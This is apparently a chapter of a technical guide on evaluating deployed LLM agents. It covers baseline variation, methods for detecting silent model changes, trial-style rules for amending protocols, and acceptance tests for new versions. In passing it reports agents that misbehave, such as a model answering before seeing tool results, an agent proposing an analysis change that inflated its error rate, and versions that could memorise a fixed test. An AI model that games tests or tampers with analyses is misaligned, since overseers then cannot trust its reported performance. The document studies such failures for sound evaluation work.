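### How much an unchanged agent varies

Models often answer the same question differently when asked twice, so a changed answer is weak evidence that the model or its configuration has changed. Chishti and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4's output for a database function passed every test one day and failed one the next, and took this to suggest a silent infrastructure change. Ordinary variation between runs could also explain it. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) counts a difference as drift only if it exceeds the variation between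 repeated runs of the same configuration.

An evaluator can measure that variation by running the same version twice on the same tasks, changing nothing. Kaplan did this for 40 configurations of two small open models in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). On 180 questions about self-interested behaviour, the two runs typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. Without such a baseline, an evaluator who saw a 3-point fall could easily have reported drift.

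Aggregate results are steadier than individual answers. When Huang sent identical prompts to GPT-5.6 Luna 3 to 14 days apart, 85.6% of the answers matched, but the model's average position moved by 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers matched 97.5% of the time after four weeks, so each model needs its own baseline.

The baseline also shows how small a change the tests can detect. If a share *d* of the tasks changes between success and failure when nobody has altered the agent, and there are *n* tasks, then:

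Standard deviation of the difference between two runs = √(*d* / *n*)

Suppose that 20 of the refund agent's 200 test tasks flip between two unchanged runs. The standard deviation of the difference in scores is √(0.10 / 200), or 2.2 points, so the two scores will usually differ by less than 4.4 points. Kaplan uses 2.8 standard deviations as the smallest change that a test will detect 80% of the time, which here is 6.3 points. Detecting a change half that size would take four times as many tasks.

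Both runs should cover different hours and days, because a provider's hardware and workload vary. Kaplan's unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers. Evaluators who use a model as the rater should also repeat the scoring. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two snapshots of Claude Sonnet changed their verdicts on 5.16% and 14.71% of items when they judged them again.

### Methods for detecting a change

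The most direct method is to send the agent a fixed set of tasks at regular intervals and grade the results. For the refund agent, these could be old requests, handled with copies of the tools so that no money moves. Fixed tasks can run through the whole scaffold, so they can expose a changed tool as well as a changed model, and they measure something the evaluator cares about. But they are expensive to run. Chauvin and colleagues mention a project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A change can also go unnoticed if gains on some tasks cancel losses on others in the total score.

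The reasoning setting affects which changes fixed tasks can detect. Kaplan trained a model on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful. Its answers about self-interest were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on good advice when reasoning was on, but 30 points worse when it was off. Evaluators should test with the setting the agent uses, but a second set of tests with reasoning off may detect changes that the first misses.

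Token-probability tracking is much cheaper. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and some providers will return the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens. In the version that Chauvin and colleagues developed, the evaluator:

1. Sends the single letter "x" repeatedly, asks for one token in reply, and saves the logarithms of the probabilities.
2. Averages each token's value over an earlier period and again over a later one.
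3. Calculates the size of the difference for each token and averages these differences into a single score.
4. Mixes the responses from both periods, splits them at random many times, and recalculates the score for each split. If few random splits give a score as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

The last step, a permutation test, is necessary because the probabilities fluctuate even when nobody has changed anything. For their hourly monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues replaced the test with a stricter rule. They compared each 24-hour period with the next and flagged a change only when the score was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and exceeded a fixed minimum.

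If a provider does not return probabilities, the evaluator can compare the text of the answers. Model equality testing, introduced by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, samples many answers to the same prompts from two periods and tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. The version that Chauvin and colleagues tested uses 25 prompts with 50-token answers and measures how many positions differ between two texts. The test does not depend on whether the answers are correct, so the prompts can be about anything.

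*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reduces the cost by using prompts on which the model is almost equally likely to give either of two answers. A tiny change in the model can then noticeably change how often it gives each answer. The paper reports detection comparable to methods that use more than the output text, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best text-only method. However, the evaluator has to find suitable prompts for each model, and possibly again after each change.

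Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe a monitoring service that they run themselves. It sends 800 short requests every few hours and converts the answers into lists of numbers that reflect their content. The resulting "fingerprint" is unrelated to OpenAI's field of the same name. For each prompt the service compares the new answers with a baseline:

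Distance = 2 × (average gap between old and new answers) − (average gap among old answers) − (average gap among new answers)

If the average gaps were 0.30, 0.20 and 0.22, the distance would be 0.18. If the model had not changed, the distance would be close to zero. The service sums the distances over all prompts, runs a permutation test, and accumulates evidence using e-values, which stay valid however often someone checks them. When the evidence passes a threshold, the service declares a change and makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline.

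In controlled tests, the service detected a new model family, a new model version, different serving software and reduced numerical precision at the next fingerprint. A small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 hourly fingerprints to detect. Each change produced exactly one alarm.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Sensitivity | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed graded questions (100 on algebra) | Ordinary answers | $332 a year | Detected removal of 6% of a model's weights | The no-change baseline sets the threshold |
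| Token-probability tracking | Token probabilities | $0.14 a year | Detected removal of 0.1% of weights | Rate in live use unknown |
| Model equality testing | Ordinary answers | $146 a year | Needed removal of half the weights | Fixed rate per test, so repeated tests add up |
| Fingerprints with e-values | Ordinary answers | 800 short requests each time | Detected four of five changes at once | None in the controlled tests |

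The first three rows come from Chauvin and colleagues, who priced hourly sampling at GPT-4.1's rates and tested small open models with ten answers per prompt. They were comparing their own method with others, which would be more sensitive with more answers per prompt. No method detected LoRA fine-tuning, a light form of retraining that barely alters the weights, well. Token probabilities are also often unavailable. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 23% of the endpoints that responded supplied them.

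Frequent testing needs a stricter threshold than a single test does. An eight-week run contains 1,344 hours, so hourly tests at the 5% level would give about 67 false alarms even if the model never changed. Both the 12-standard-deviation rule and the accumulated e-values avoid this, but they react more slowly to small changes.

A highly sensitive method can also raise an alarm over a hardware change that shifts token probabilities but has no noticeable effect on the agent's work. It is sensible to run a cheap method every hour, and the fixed tasks daily and after every alarm. Evaluators should check their contracts first, because Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers had terms that prohibit benchmarking or could discourage it.

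### When an alarm sounds during the run

The evaluator should first compare version identifiers to check whether their own team changed the agent, and then repeat the test. Asking the provider is also worthwhile, but the evaluator should not wait for an answer. When Leshin and colleagues asked the host Parasail about an alarm in December 2025, it confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed, but many of the queries that Chauvin and colleagues sent got no useful answer.

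The evaluator next has to date the change, which may have happened well before the alarm. A method that compares one 24-hour period with the next responds most strongly a full day after a change, and the small temperature change took 18 hours to detect. The evaluator therefore checks the saved test results to find when they last matched the baseline and when they first clearly differed. Suppose they matched until 06:00 on 12 November and differed from 15:00. Tasks before 06:00 belong to the old version and tasks after 15:00 to a new one, even though both have the same hash. The evaluator marks the tasks in between as uncertain and measures a new no-change baseline. If the change was too small to date this precisely, the uncertain period should be longer.

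Someone who has not seen the agent's success rates should then decide how to use the marked tasks. The decision depends mostly on what the evaluation is meant to estimate. An estimate for the frozen version can use only the tasks before 06:00, while an estimate for the maintained service uses all of them. If the run randomly assigns two prompts and both rely on the altered model, the comparison remains fair within each period, and the evaluator can analyse the periods separately. The person deciding can also use results from the fixed tasks, because those tasks do not count towards the agent's score.

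Looking at the success rates before deciding whether to keep uncertain tasks would bias the result. Suppose 900 tasks have a success rate of 74% and another 100 are uncertain. If the uncertain tasks have a success rate of 64%, dropping them raises the overall score from 73% to 74%. If their rate is 84%, keeping them raises the score from 74% to 75%. As with estimands, a team that chose afterwards could pick the more flattering score, so it should log the decision, the reasons and the date before anyone opens the results.

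## Setting the rules for changes before the run starts

A team that has to classify a change halfway through a run often knows, or can guess, which decision would improve the result. It can avoid this by agreeing on how to treat each type of change, and writing those rules into the protocol, before the first counted task.

Deciding only afterwards whether a change began a new run raises the false positive rate. Suppose the refund agent's true success rate is exactly 70%, and the company tests at the 5% level whether it differs from a 70% target. Halfway through, an engineer edits the prompt, with no effect on performance. If the team can then report either all the tasks or only those after the edit, the chance that at least one of these results shows a false difference is 8.3%. With four such edits at equal intervals, and the option to count from the beginning or from any edit, the chance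 is about 14%.

### How regulators sort changes to a study

Regulators of drugs and medical devices have classified mid-study changes for decades. In the US federal regulations, available online in the eCFR, § 312.30 covers drug trials and § 812.35, *Supplemental applications*, covers device trials. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) last amended the drug rule in 2009 and the device rule in December 2025. For AI devices on the market, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers updates that makers and the agency agree on in advance.

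In the table, "sponsor" means the company or institution responsible for the trial, and "ethics board" means the committee that protects the trial's participants.

| Rule | Trigger | Who has to agree | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug trial: amendment | A significant effect on participants' safety or, in later-phase trials, on the study's scope or scientific quality | The ethics board approves; the FDA receives the change for review | Both before the change |
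| US drug trial: hazard | An apparent immediate hazard to participants | Nobody beforehand | At once, then notify the FDA and the ethics board |
| US device trial: approval | Any change that fits none of the three routes below | The FDA, and the ethics board where appropriate | Before the change |
| US device trial: emergency | A threat to a participant's life or physical well-being | Nobody beforehand | Report within five working days |
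| US device trial: five-day notice | A device change that is not a significant redesign, or a protocol change that does not affect the data's validity, the study's soundness or the participants | The sponsor, with documented evidence | Notify the FDA within five working days of the change |
| US device trial: annual report | Minor changes, for example to labelling or monitoring procedures | The sponsor | In the next annual report |
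| US change control plan | An update to a marketed AI device that the plan already describes | The FDA approves the plan | No new application for each update |
| EU AI Act, Article 60 | A real-world test of a high-risk AI system | The national market surveillance authority | Before the test |

A drug sponsor has to send the FDA an amendment before changing a trial, but it has to wait only for the ethics board's approval, not the FDA's. Changes that need an amendment include raising the dose, adding a control group and dropping a safety test. A device sponsor has to wait for the FDA's approval too, unless the change qualifies for a simpler process.

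FDA's *Changes or Modifications During the Conduct of a Clinical Investigation* (2001) explains how a device sponsor can decide whether a change needs prior approval. The sponsor starts with a risk analysis. If the change brings a new type of risk or alters the device's basic principle of operation, the sponsor asks for approval. Otherwise, it tests whether the change has significantly altered the design. A company could switch a catheter from PVC to silicone without prior approval if tests showed no significant change in its strength, flexibility or compatibility with the body. But if tests showed that a seemingly minor change to the width of the catheter's channel compromised the intended flow rate, the company would have to correct the problem or ask for approval. Agent teams can likewise give more weight to a change's measured effect than to its apparent size.

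Agent evaluations should not copy the condition that a device change qualifies for five-day notice only if it responds to information gathered during the study. The condition makes sense for engineering, since a trial may reveal that a catheter tip snags on a stent. In an agent evaluation, it would favour the changes most likely to bias the result, because a team that edits the prompt after a bad week will usually see the score recover whether or not the edit helped.

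Change control plans avoid that problem because the maker describes its updates before it has the data. According to the FDA, Congress gave it express authority to approve these plans in December 2022. The agency issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and a newer version in August 2025. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists three parts of a plan: the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) suggests that plans may particularly suit AI devices designed to evolve. Some modifications still require a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). An agent protocol could use the same structure: "We will move to the provider's next snapshot if it passes the acceptance test in Appendix B."

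Article 60 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers tests of certain high-risk systems outside the Act's supervised "sandboxes". The provider submits a testing plan, and if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the plan is normally treated as approved. A test can last six months, and the provider can extend it by another six after notifying the authority and explaining why. The article is less detailed about changes than the US device rule and has no graded list of them, so a provider that expects to update its agent during the test would do well to describe the updates in the plan.

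### Planned changes and changes made after seeing the data

The US trial rules focus mainly on what a change could harm, but the statistics also depend on when someone decided to make it. ICH, which wrote the estimand guideline discussed earlier, makes this distinction in its draft guideline on adaptive designs, published in the US as FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025). An adaptive design allows changes based on interim results if the protocol specified them before the trial began. E20 does not cover amendments that a monitoring committee proposes after unexpected interim results, or changes based entirely on information from outside the trial.

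For the refund agent, a planned modification might be "If the cheaper of the two prompts succeeds on fewer than 60% of its first 400 tasks, we will stop using it." Dropping that prompt because its results looked bad in week three would be an unplanned modification.

Even a planned modification needs a statistical analysis that accounts for it. ICH warns that if researchers change the sample size based on the effect seen so far, then analyse the data as if they had not, the Type I error rate can more than double. The protocol therefore has to specify the timing of interim analyses, the type of modification, the rule for making it and the statistical method. ICH also advises sponsors to keep modifications few and simple in trials meant to confirm an effect, which is a reason to experiment with agent prompts before the run.

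Adaptive designs also work badly when participants join quickly but outcomes take a long time to appear. Agent evaluations often have this problem. A refund counts as correct only if the customer does not reopen it within 14 days, so at the end of week four the team has complete outcomes only for the first two weeks. In an eight-week run with steady traffic, that is a quarter of the tasks.

ICH endorsed the E20 draft on 25 June 2025. The FDA published it that September, marked "Not for implementation". It was still a draft in February 2026, when the European Medicines Agency published *Overview of comments received* (2026), 77 pages of responses for ICH's working group to consider.

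The responses mostly welcomed a common guideline, but industry groups objected to having to justify every adaptive design. EFPIA, which represents drug companies in Europe, argued that the draft treats even long-established designs, such as those with planned interim looks for stopping early, as poorly understood. It added that fixed designs have risks too, because a trial without interim looks may keep patients on a failing treatment until the end. A group of industry statisticians agreed that the draft seems to require much more justification for adaptive designs than for fixed ones, according to *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026). ACRO, an association of research contractors, wanted the effort of comparing designs to match the size of the adaptation.

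EFPIA also criticised the draft for being too loose. ICH refers to an "anticipated" rule for each modification and recommends methods that stay valid if the committee departs from it, for example by choosing a lower dose because of an unexpected safety problem. EFPIA replied that such methods can be so conservative that the trial loses the efficiency that was the reason to adapt. It also objected that readers cannot tell whether the sponsor fixed the design in advance.

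The complaint about loose rules matters more in agent evaluations than the complaint about paperwork, because a company evaluating its own agent rarely has a regulator asking for justification or an independent committee deciding when to depart from a rule. The company should therefore treat its planned rules as binding unless someone is being harmed.

### Sorting changes to an agent

An agent protocol can sort changes into four classes by the response they require. The team logs a "record only" change and carries on. If a change requires an acceptance test, the team checks the new version on stored tasks before it handles live ones. If it requires an overlap period, the old and new versions both handle live tasks for a time. If it requires a new run, the team counts later tasks separately from earlier ones.

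| Change | Class | Reason | When to use a stricter class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling fix in a prompt | Record only | The meaning stays the same, and the daily fixed tasks should expose a large surprise | The fix touches a number, a condition, a "not" or a tool's name: acceptance test |
| Prompt rewrite | Acceptance test | Nobody can reliably predict the effect from the wording | The rewrite changes when the agent acts, asks or stops: overlap period |
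| New tool | Overlap period | Extra tools can make the agent worse at tasks it already handled | The tool allows a new kind of irreversible action: new run |
| Wider permissions | New run | The agent takes on new tasks and can do new kinds of harm | Already the strictest class |
| Snapshot retired by the provider | Overlap period, starting when the provider announces the date | The whole model changes | The old snapshot goes before the overlap can start: new run |
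| Emergency safety patch | Patch at once, acceptance test afterwards | Preventing harm comes before protecting the data | The patch also alters ordinary tasks: overlap period |
| New definition of success | New run | Old and new scores measure different things | Already the strictest class |

These classes suit a run meant to evaluate a maintained service or compare versions. If the run is meant to evaluate one frozen version, even a spelling fix in the prompt should wait until the run ends.

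Wider permissions are in the strictest class because they introduce a new type of risk, just as a device sponsor must go to the FDA when a change does so. Raising the agent's refund limit from $50 to $200, for example, brings in larger claims and makes each mistake more expensive. The team can keep requests under $50 in the original run if it logs them separately. New tools get an overlap period because of the losses in *EvoHarnessBench*, described earlier.

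Data that the agent consults can be harder to classify than its prompts. TrialGPT 2.0 is a system that recommends clinical trials to cancer patients' doctors. Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching*, require local revalidation before clinical use after any substantive change to its model, prompts, retrieval module, matching policy or list of available trials. During their live evaluation, which covered 27 patients from February to July 2026, they refreshed the list of trials every week. They recorded the rest of the configuration and stated that their results applied only to the versions and lists they had used.

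Counting every refresh as a new version would have produced about 26 versions for 27 patients. Counting only "substantive" changes avoids that, but the paper does not define the term. A protocol could set a limit, for example by recording a weekly refresh without counting it as a new version unless it replaces more than a tenth of the list, adds a new source or changes the format.

*Measure Before You Manage* (2026) shows when separate runs are sensible. It tested two ways of managing a coding agent's memory and did not pool the results, because the studies differed in their budgets, tasks and the software that ran the agent.

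### Small edits with large effects

Changes on the borderline between "record only" and "acceptance test" cause the most trouble, because a short edit can greatly change an agent's behavior. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, studied agents that had to answer questions with a search tool that sometimes failed. In one condition, they added a single sentence telling the agent it could also answer from its own knowledge. Two small models behaved almost the same as before, but a third, Qwen3-8B, began to answer too soon. On questions where the tool would have recovered after three failures, the model answered before seeing any real result 55% of the time.

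The model's average success rate across six test conditions fell only from 44.8% to 42.3%. An acceptance test based on success rate alone could easily have passed this edit, so the test should also measure behaviour, such as how often the agent uses its tools and when it stops.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) reports a larger shift in an agent that chooses its own research topics. None of the 15 topics it proposed in one development run concerned societal problems. After Fujimura removed a restriction to computer science and added a sentence suggesting societal problems and open data, 14 of the next 15 topics concerned such problems. Other instructions changed at the same time, so the added sentence may not account for the whole shift.

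It is therefore better to classify an edit by whether it could change what the agent does on any task than by how many words it changes, and to choose the stricter class when two people disagree. Ten "record only" edits can add up to a rewrite, so Mohr and colleagues' advice to compare each version with the first applies here too.

### Who decides, and what they may see

The person who classifies a change should not know how it would affect the result. In clinical trials this is called blinding. Researchers comparing two treatments can often adjust the sample size using the combined data, without knowing which patients received which treatment. ICH says this needs fewer safeguards than an adjustment based on the difference between the groups.

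A run that compares two prompts can work the same way, with the decider seeing the success rate for both prompts together. A run with only one agent has no blinded version of its success rate, because the overall rate is the result. In that case the decider can look at:

- the exact text or code that would change
- results on the fixed tasks
- operational figures such as outages, costs and the number of tasks received
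- announcements from the model provider or a tool supplier

Engineers cannot be fully blinded, since they find faults by reading failed tasks, but they can describe a fault and propose a fix without assigning its class. Someone who has not seen the scores then assigns the class from the table. In a small company, this could be a colleague from another team. The engineers should also record whether a live failure prompted the change, because a fix made in response to bad results is harder to evaluate fairly than one made after a provider's announcement.

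A second AI model can do part of the checking. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026), a model from a different family audited the study's design and integrity in separate sessions. The audit could make a result inconclusive but could not turn a failed test into a pass. That limit is sensible because it prevents a mistaken or overly agreeable auditor from giving the researchers a finding that their tests did not support.

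Some changes should not be allowed once data start to arrive, no matter who approves them. *Patching the Protocol* (Chen, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) prohibits later changes to the success criteria, thresholds and scoring rule. It argues that if the scoring was wrong from the start, no check can confirm that the earlier scores are sound. A team that discovers such a fault can still report the planned score, explain what is wrong with it, and label any corrected score as exploratory.

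### Writing an amendment

An amendment is a dated, reasoned change to the protocol after the run has begun. For drug trials, § 312.30 requires a prominent label, a brief description of the change and a reference to the protocol it alters, all before the change takes effect. An agent team also has to state what the deciders had seen and what happens to the data already collected. An invented example for the refund agent:

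```text
AMENDMENT 3 to protocol 1.0 (28 September 2026)
Written:       19 November 2026, 14:10 UTC
Takes effect:  first task after 20 November 2026, 06:00 UTC
Change:        refund tool converts Canadian dollars at the day's rate
               (exact difference: tool-diff-3)
Reason:        the tool used a fixed rate from 2024
Found by:      payments team, in its own tests
Results seen:  none, by the engineer or the decider
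Class:         acceptance test
Earlier data:  unaffected; script check-3 searches the counted tasks
               for currencies other than US dollars (0 of 1,640)
Decided by:    head of internal audit
```

The line about earlier data follows a rule from Chen and colleagues that a claim that a change leaves collected data unaffected has to come with a check readers can run. One of their experiments crashed after producing 37 pairs of scheduling problems because the program did not replace test problems that had no workable schedule. They corrected the program and kept the 37 pairs, since a script could confirm that each already had a workable schedule.

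They made the other two repairs before collecting any data, after small trial runs exposed the problems. In one, the experiment required paying each of 20 simulated workers at least 3 units from a budget of 50, so no solution could pass. In the other, a fault gave every solution the same score. The program didn't crash or raise an error, so without the trial run it would have produced a full set of worthless results. An agent team should likewise run a few tasks through the whole system before the evaluation starts and discard the results. Chen and colleagues audited only three cases, all their own, so their rules are sensible but untested outside their own work.

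Software can enforce some of these rules. The record system in *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) requires a reason for any amendment to a frozen plan, and it computes the difference between the two versions instead of relying on the author's summary. The runner in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* will not start unless the protocol and code match the sealed files. That study committed five amendments before collecting the data they affected.

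The log should be append-only, so that nobody can rewrite earlier entries, and someone outside the team should be able to confirm its dates. Zhang and colleagues kept one append-only document, with amendments numbered up to A20, and froze each amendment before the runs it applied to. They also listed six deviations, most of them small, such as a longer text limit for an agent whose transcript no longer fit. They did not deposit the document with an outside registry, so readers have to trust their dates. Chen and colleagues put theirs in a public archive that records the date of each deposit.

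Freezing an amendment before the next run does not help if the people who wrote it have already seen results on the same questions. Zhang and colleagues had seen such results when they adopted their main measure. It is the difference between how often an agent stops searching after an unbroken series of useless results and how often it stops at the same step when an earlier result was useful. They therefore repeated the test on 300 new questions, and the result is much better evidence for the measure than the date they froze the amendment. When the scaffold forced agents to answer after five useless results in a row, the difference was 33 to 37 percentage points on the original questions and 30 to 35 on the new ones.

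Fujimura registered a hash of every file in the research system, along with its models, settings and time limits. The plan was to count five runs and exclude a pilot, but after seeing the results of three runs, Fujimura amended it to count the pilot and cancel the fifth run. The paper reports this as a deviation. The hashes showed that the pilot had used the same system, but they could not show that the results had no influence on the decision.

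The paper gives every score, so readers can check how counting the pilot affected the results, but not what the cancelled run would have scored. Two AI reviewers rated the five papers that the system wrote, and both gave their lowest or joint-lowest average score to the one from the pilot. Counting the pilot lowered the overall average from 5.5 to 5.4 with one reviewer and from about 4.3 to 4.1 with the other, so it did not make the system look better.

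### Do the rules slow down needed fixes?

Every rule like this adds some delay, which a team under pressure may resent. Regulators prevent the most harmful delays by letting researchers act first when someone is in danger, and an agent protocol needs the same exception. If the agent is sending refunds to the wrong customers, the engineer should fix it immediately and write the amendment afterwards, for example within one working day.

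For ordinary fixes, the delay depends on the class of change. An acceptance test on a few hundred stored tasks can often finish the same day. Frequent amendments are also workable. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), a study of agents that pass work to one another, went from version 1.2 of its protocol to version 1.11 in 23 days, with a hash for each version. Readers can see from the log that only the first three versions came before any model had run.

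Overlap periods cause more failures when the upgrade is an improvement. Suppose an upgrade raises the share of requests settled correctly by 4.6 percentage points, and a two-week overlap keeps half of 500 requests on the old version. The company would settle about 12 fewer requests correctly than if it had switched at once. That is a small loss for finding out whether the upgrade works, but it would be too large if each failure cost a customer thousands of dollars.

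The objection is strongest for faults that do steady damage without being emergencies, such as a misleading sentence that the agent repeats to one customer in fifty. The team can prepare for many of these by listing foreseeable fixes in the protocol, each with its test, as device makers do in a change control plan. Clear examples also help, because a permissive rule saves little time if nobody is sure when it applies. The FDA found that sponsors used the five-day route less than it had expected, and both companies and its own staff asked for guidance on how to use it.

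The emergency exception also needs a limit, or it will become the normal way to make changes. The protocol should allow it only in cases of harm to users or other people, rule out low scores as a reason, and require the final report to state how often the team used it.

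## Testing a new version and bringing it into the run

When a change calls for an acceptance test, the team freezes the new version and then tries it on tasks that do not count towards the run's result. If anyone edited it during the test, the team would end up deploying a version that nobody had tested. For the refund agent, the tasks could be a few hundred old requests, run with copies of its tools.

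Simulated users can supply more tasks. In *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a team runs each proposed version of a customer-service agent against simulated customers and compares it with the current version before release. The researchers checked the simulator for an agent that handles card deliveries against 1,000 real conversations from each of four deployed versions. This comparison shows where simulated and real conversations differ, but it does not establish that the simulated company systems behave like the real ones.

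### Small gains are often false

The simplest rule is to accept any version that scores higher than the old one. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) tested this rule on five collections of prediction tasks and checked each accepted update on separate data. Between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates brought no improvement. Among updates with an apparent gain of half a point or less, 38% to 64% brought no improvement, compared with at most 4% of those with an apparent gain above two points.

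The main cause of false improvements is that developers choose the best of several candidates and then judge it on the same data, so the winner's score is partly luck. Sunaryono's method chooses a candidate on two-thirds of the data, judges it on the remaining third, and rotates the thirds. It accepts an update only if the lower limit of the estimated gain exceeds a fixed margin. This reduced the share of false improvements to at most 1.7%. The experiments used conventional prediction models such as decision trees, but a team that tries six prompts for an agent and keeps the highest scorer has the same problem.

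### Why a fixed pass mark fails

Even a well-designed test sometimes passes a bad version. If each bad version has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 bad versions passes is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). A team that edits prompts every week could reach 20 versions in five months.

The remedy is to set one error budget for the whole series of updates and give each update a shrinking share. The share for update number *r* is:

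Allowed chance of passing a bad version = total budget × 6 / (π² × *r*²)

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the shares never add up to more than the total budget, however many updates follow. With a total budget of 5%:

| Update | Allowed chance of passing if bad | Error-free tasks needed to show an error rate below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.04% | 69 |
| 2nd | 0.76% | 96 |
| 10th | 0.030% | 158 |
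| 20th | 0.0076% | 185 |

The test therefore gets stricter quickly, but the number of tasks it needs grows slowly. The twentieth update needs fewer than three times as many tasks as the first. Rejected versions also use up the budget, so a team cannot restart the count after a failure.

A generous tolerance can also let quality decline. If each version may be up to two points worse than the one before, ten versions can lose 20 points and still pass every test. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) therefore compares abilities that must not decline with a fixed reference version. Replacing the reference requires testing the new one against the old, and the tolerances of successive replacements add up.

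Lonkar also simulated a rater that favours new versions. Harmful updates lowered the true score by 0.10, but the rater overstated the score by 0.25. A test that used the rater's scores without checking them for bias accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated series, while a test that first measured the bias on a separate sample accepted none. However, even with 5,000 test cases and 5,000 calibration cases for each measure, the second test accepted only 53% to 76% of the good updates. Few agent teams could collect samples that large, and Lonkar has not tried the method on a real agent.

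### Continual validation

Sun and colleagues apply the shrinking budget to agents that make statistical decisions, in a procedure they call continual validation. For each proposed version, the tester:

1. Freezes the version.
2. Simulates new datasets in which there is no effect to find, covering a range of scenarios such as different sample sizes and dropout rates.
3. Runs the new version and a standard statistical analysis on the same datasets.
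4. Calculates an upper limit on the version's Type I error rate in each scenario, using that update's share of the budget.
5. Deploys the version only if the limit is at most 4.52% in every scenario.

The threshold is below the 5% target to leave room for a 0.5% chance that a bad version is ever deployed. The datasets must be new each time because developers can fit a version to a fixed test, even unintentionally. In the extreme case, a version could memorize the right decision for every stored dataset and be wrong on all others.

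The two experiments used the drug-equivalence and product-launch agents described earlier, which Claude Sonnet 5.5 updated over ten rounds. The researchers ran each acceptance method 20 times. They measured power against an ideal tester that had separate estimates of each version's error rate and power.

| Acceptance method | Runs that deployed a version above 5% error (drug / launch) | Power retained (drug / launch) |
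|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% / 60% | – |
| Accept if power improves | 100% / 95% | – |
| Fixed benchmark | 20% / 0% | – / 98% |
| Choose from a list approved in advance | 0% / 0% | 52% / 80% |
| Continual validation | 0% / 0% | 82% / 96% |

Continual validation kept both agents' error rates at or below 4.5% in the scenarios tested. Accepting only versions with more power gave the launch agent error rates of up to 81.7%, compared with 18.3% with no test. An acceptance test therefore has to limit errors as well as check for gains.

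The fixed benchmark did well on the launch agent because it happened to cover every scenario in which an update was harmful. Rejections could also help the developer. In one run, Claude proposed checking the launch data daily, which raised the error rate to 17%. After the tester rejected this, Claude devised a rule that allowed an early launch only on very strong evidence and adjusted the final threshold to compensate.

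The guarantee covers only the simulated scenarios, and it assumes that a version cannot distinguish simulated data from real data. In scenarios outside the validation set, the drug agent's error rate occasionally exceeded 5%, reaching 5.8% when patients' dropout depended on their results. The team also has to freeze the agent's memory between updates, pin a hosted model to a snapshot, and accept the first decision on each case instead of rerunning the agent until it produces the desired one.

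The experiments took little compute because fixed code made the final decisions, so the tester could check the rules without calling a language model. A refund agent would have to attempt every test request in full. Its team could still use the procedure by writing new invalid claims for each version and limiting the share of them that the agent may pay.

### Grading only the disagreements

If two versions give the same answer to a request, that request cannot make one score higher than the other. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses this fact to reduce the number of answers people must grade. Both versions process the same incoming tasks, and software records where they differ. The change in the error rate cannot be larger than the share of tasks on which they disagree.

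Suppose the old and new refund agents disagree on 8 of 2,000 requests. Even if the new one were wrong on all eight, its error rate in that sample would be at most 0.4 percentage points higher. If the upper limit on the disagreement rate is below the team's tolerance, the team can accept the update without grading anything. If the versions disagree more often, the team has people grade a random sample of the disagreements and weights those cases to represent the rest.

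Balachandran tested the method on 785 pairs of old and new models. With a tolerance of one point, 56% of the audits that could end in acceptance did so without any grading. The others, which had more disagreement, needed a median of 327 graded cases, compared with 2,906 when graders sampled from all tasks. In the main set of tests, the method detected 98.6% of updates that raised the error rate by two points or more. One harmful update, which simplified the model's weights, raised the error rate by a median of 14 points, although an engineer might expect it to be as harmless as reducing the weights' precision.

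The method assumes that identical outputs should get identical scores. This works for a classifier, but two refund agents could both pay $40 even though one of them had opened another customer's file. The team would have to compare the agents' actions as well as their decisions, and then far fewer tasks would match. The guarantee also does not cover open-ended text that a rater scores.

An agent's results also vary when nobody has altered it. In the earlier example, the refund agent switched between success and failure on 10% of its test tasks. Two versions of such an agent will have different outcomes on roughly 10% of tasks or more, so with a one-point tolerance, the team could never accept an update without grading.

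Graders also have to choose cases without knowing how they turned out, because picking those that led to a complaint would bias the result. If the task mix shifts, the method can give only an average over the test period, which can hide harm to a small group of users unless the team tests that group separately.

### Declaring where behaviour may change

Counting all disagreements between versions is little help when an update is supposed to change many decisions. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) have the developer describe which inputs the update should affect and publish a hash of that description before training, so nobody can change it later unnoticed. The tester then runs both versions on real traffic and, without having to grade the answers, counts the decisions that changed on any other inputs, which the paper calls leakage.

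This approach would suit the currency fix in the refund agent's sample amendment. The team could declare "requests in Canadian dollars" and treat any changed decision on a US-dollar request as leakage.

Most of the updates in the experiments changed many answers outside the declared region. Updates that adapted a model to a subject or taught it a filing rule kept only about 7% to 36% of their changes inside it. For example, medical training changed 22.1% of one model's answers to medical questions and 9.9% of its answers to everything else. Accuracy on the other questions rose by 1.1 points, so an ordinary test would have looked reassuring even though 7.7% of those answers had switched between right and wrong.

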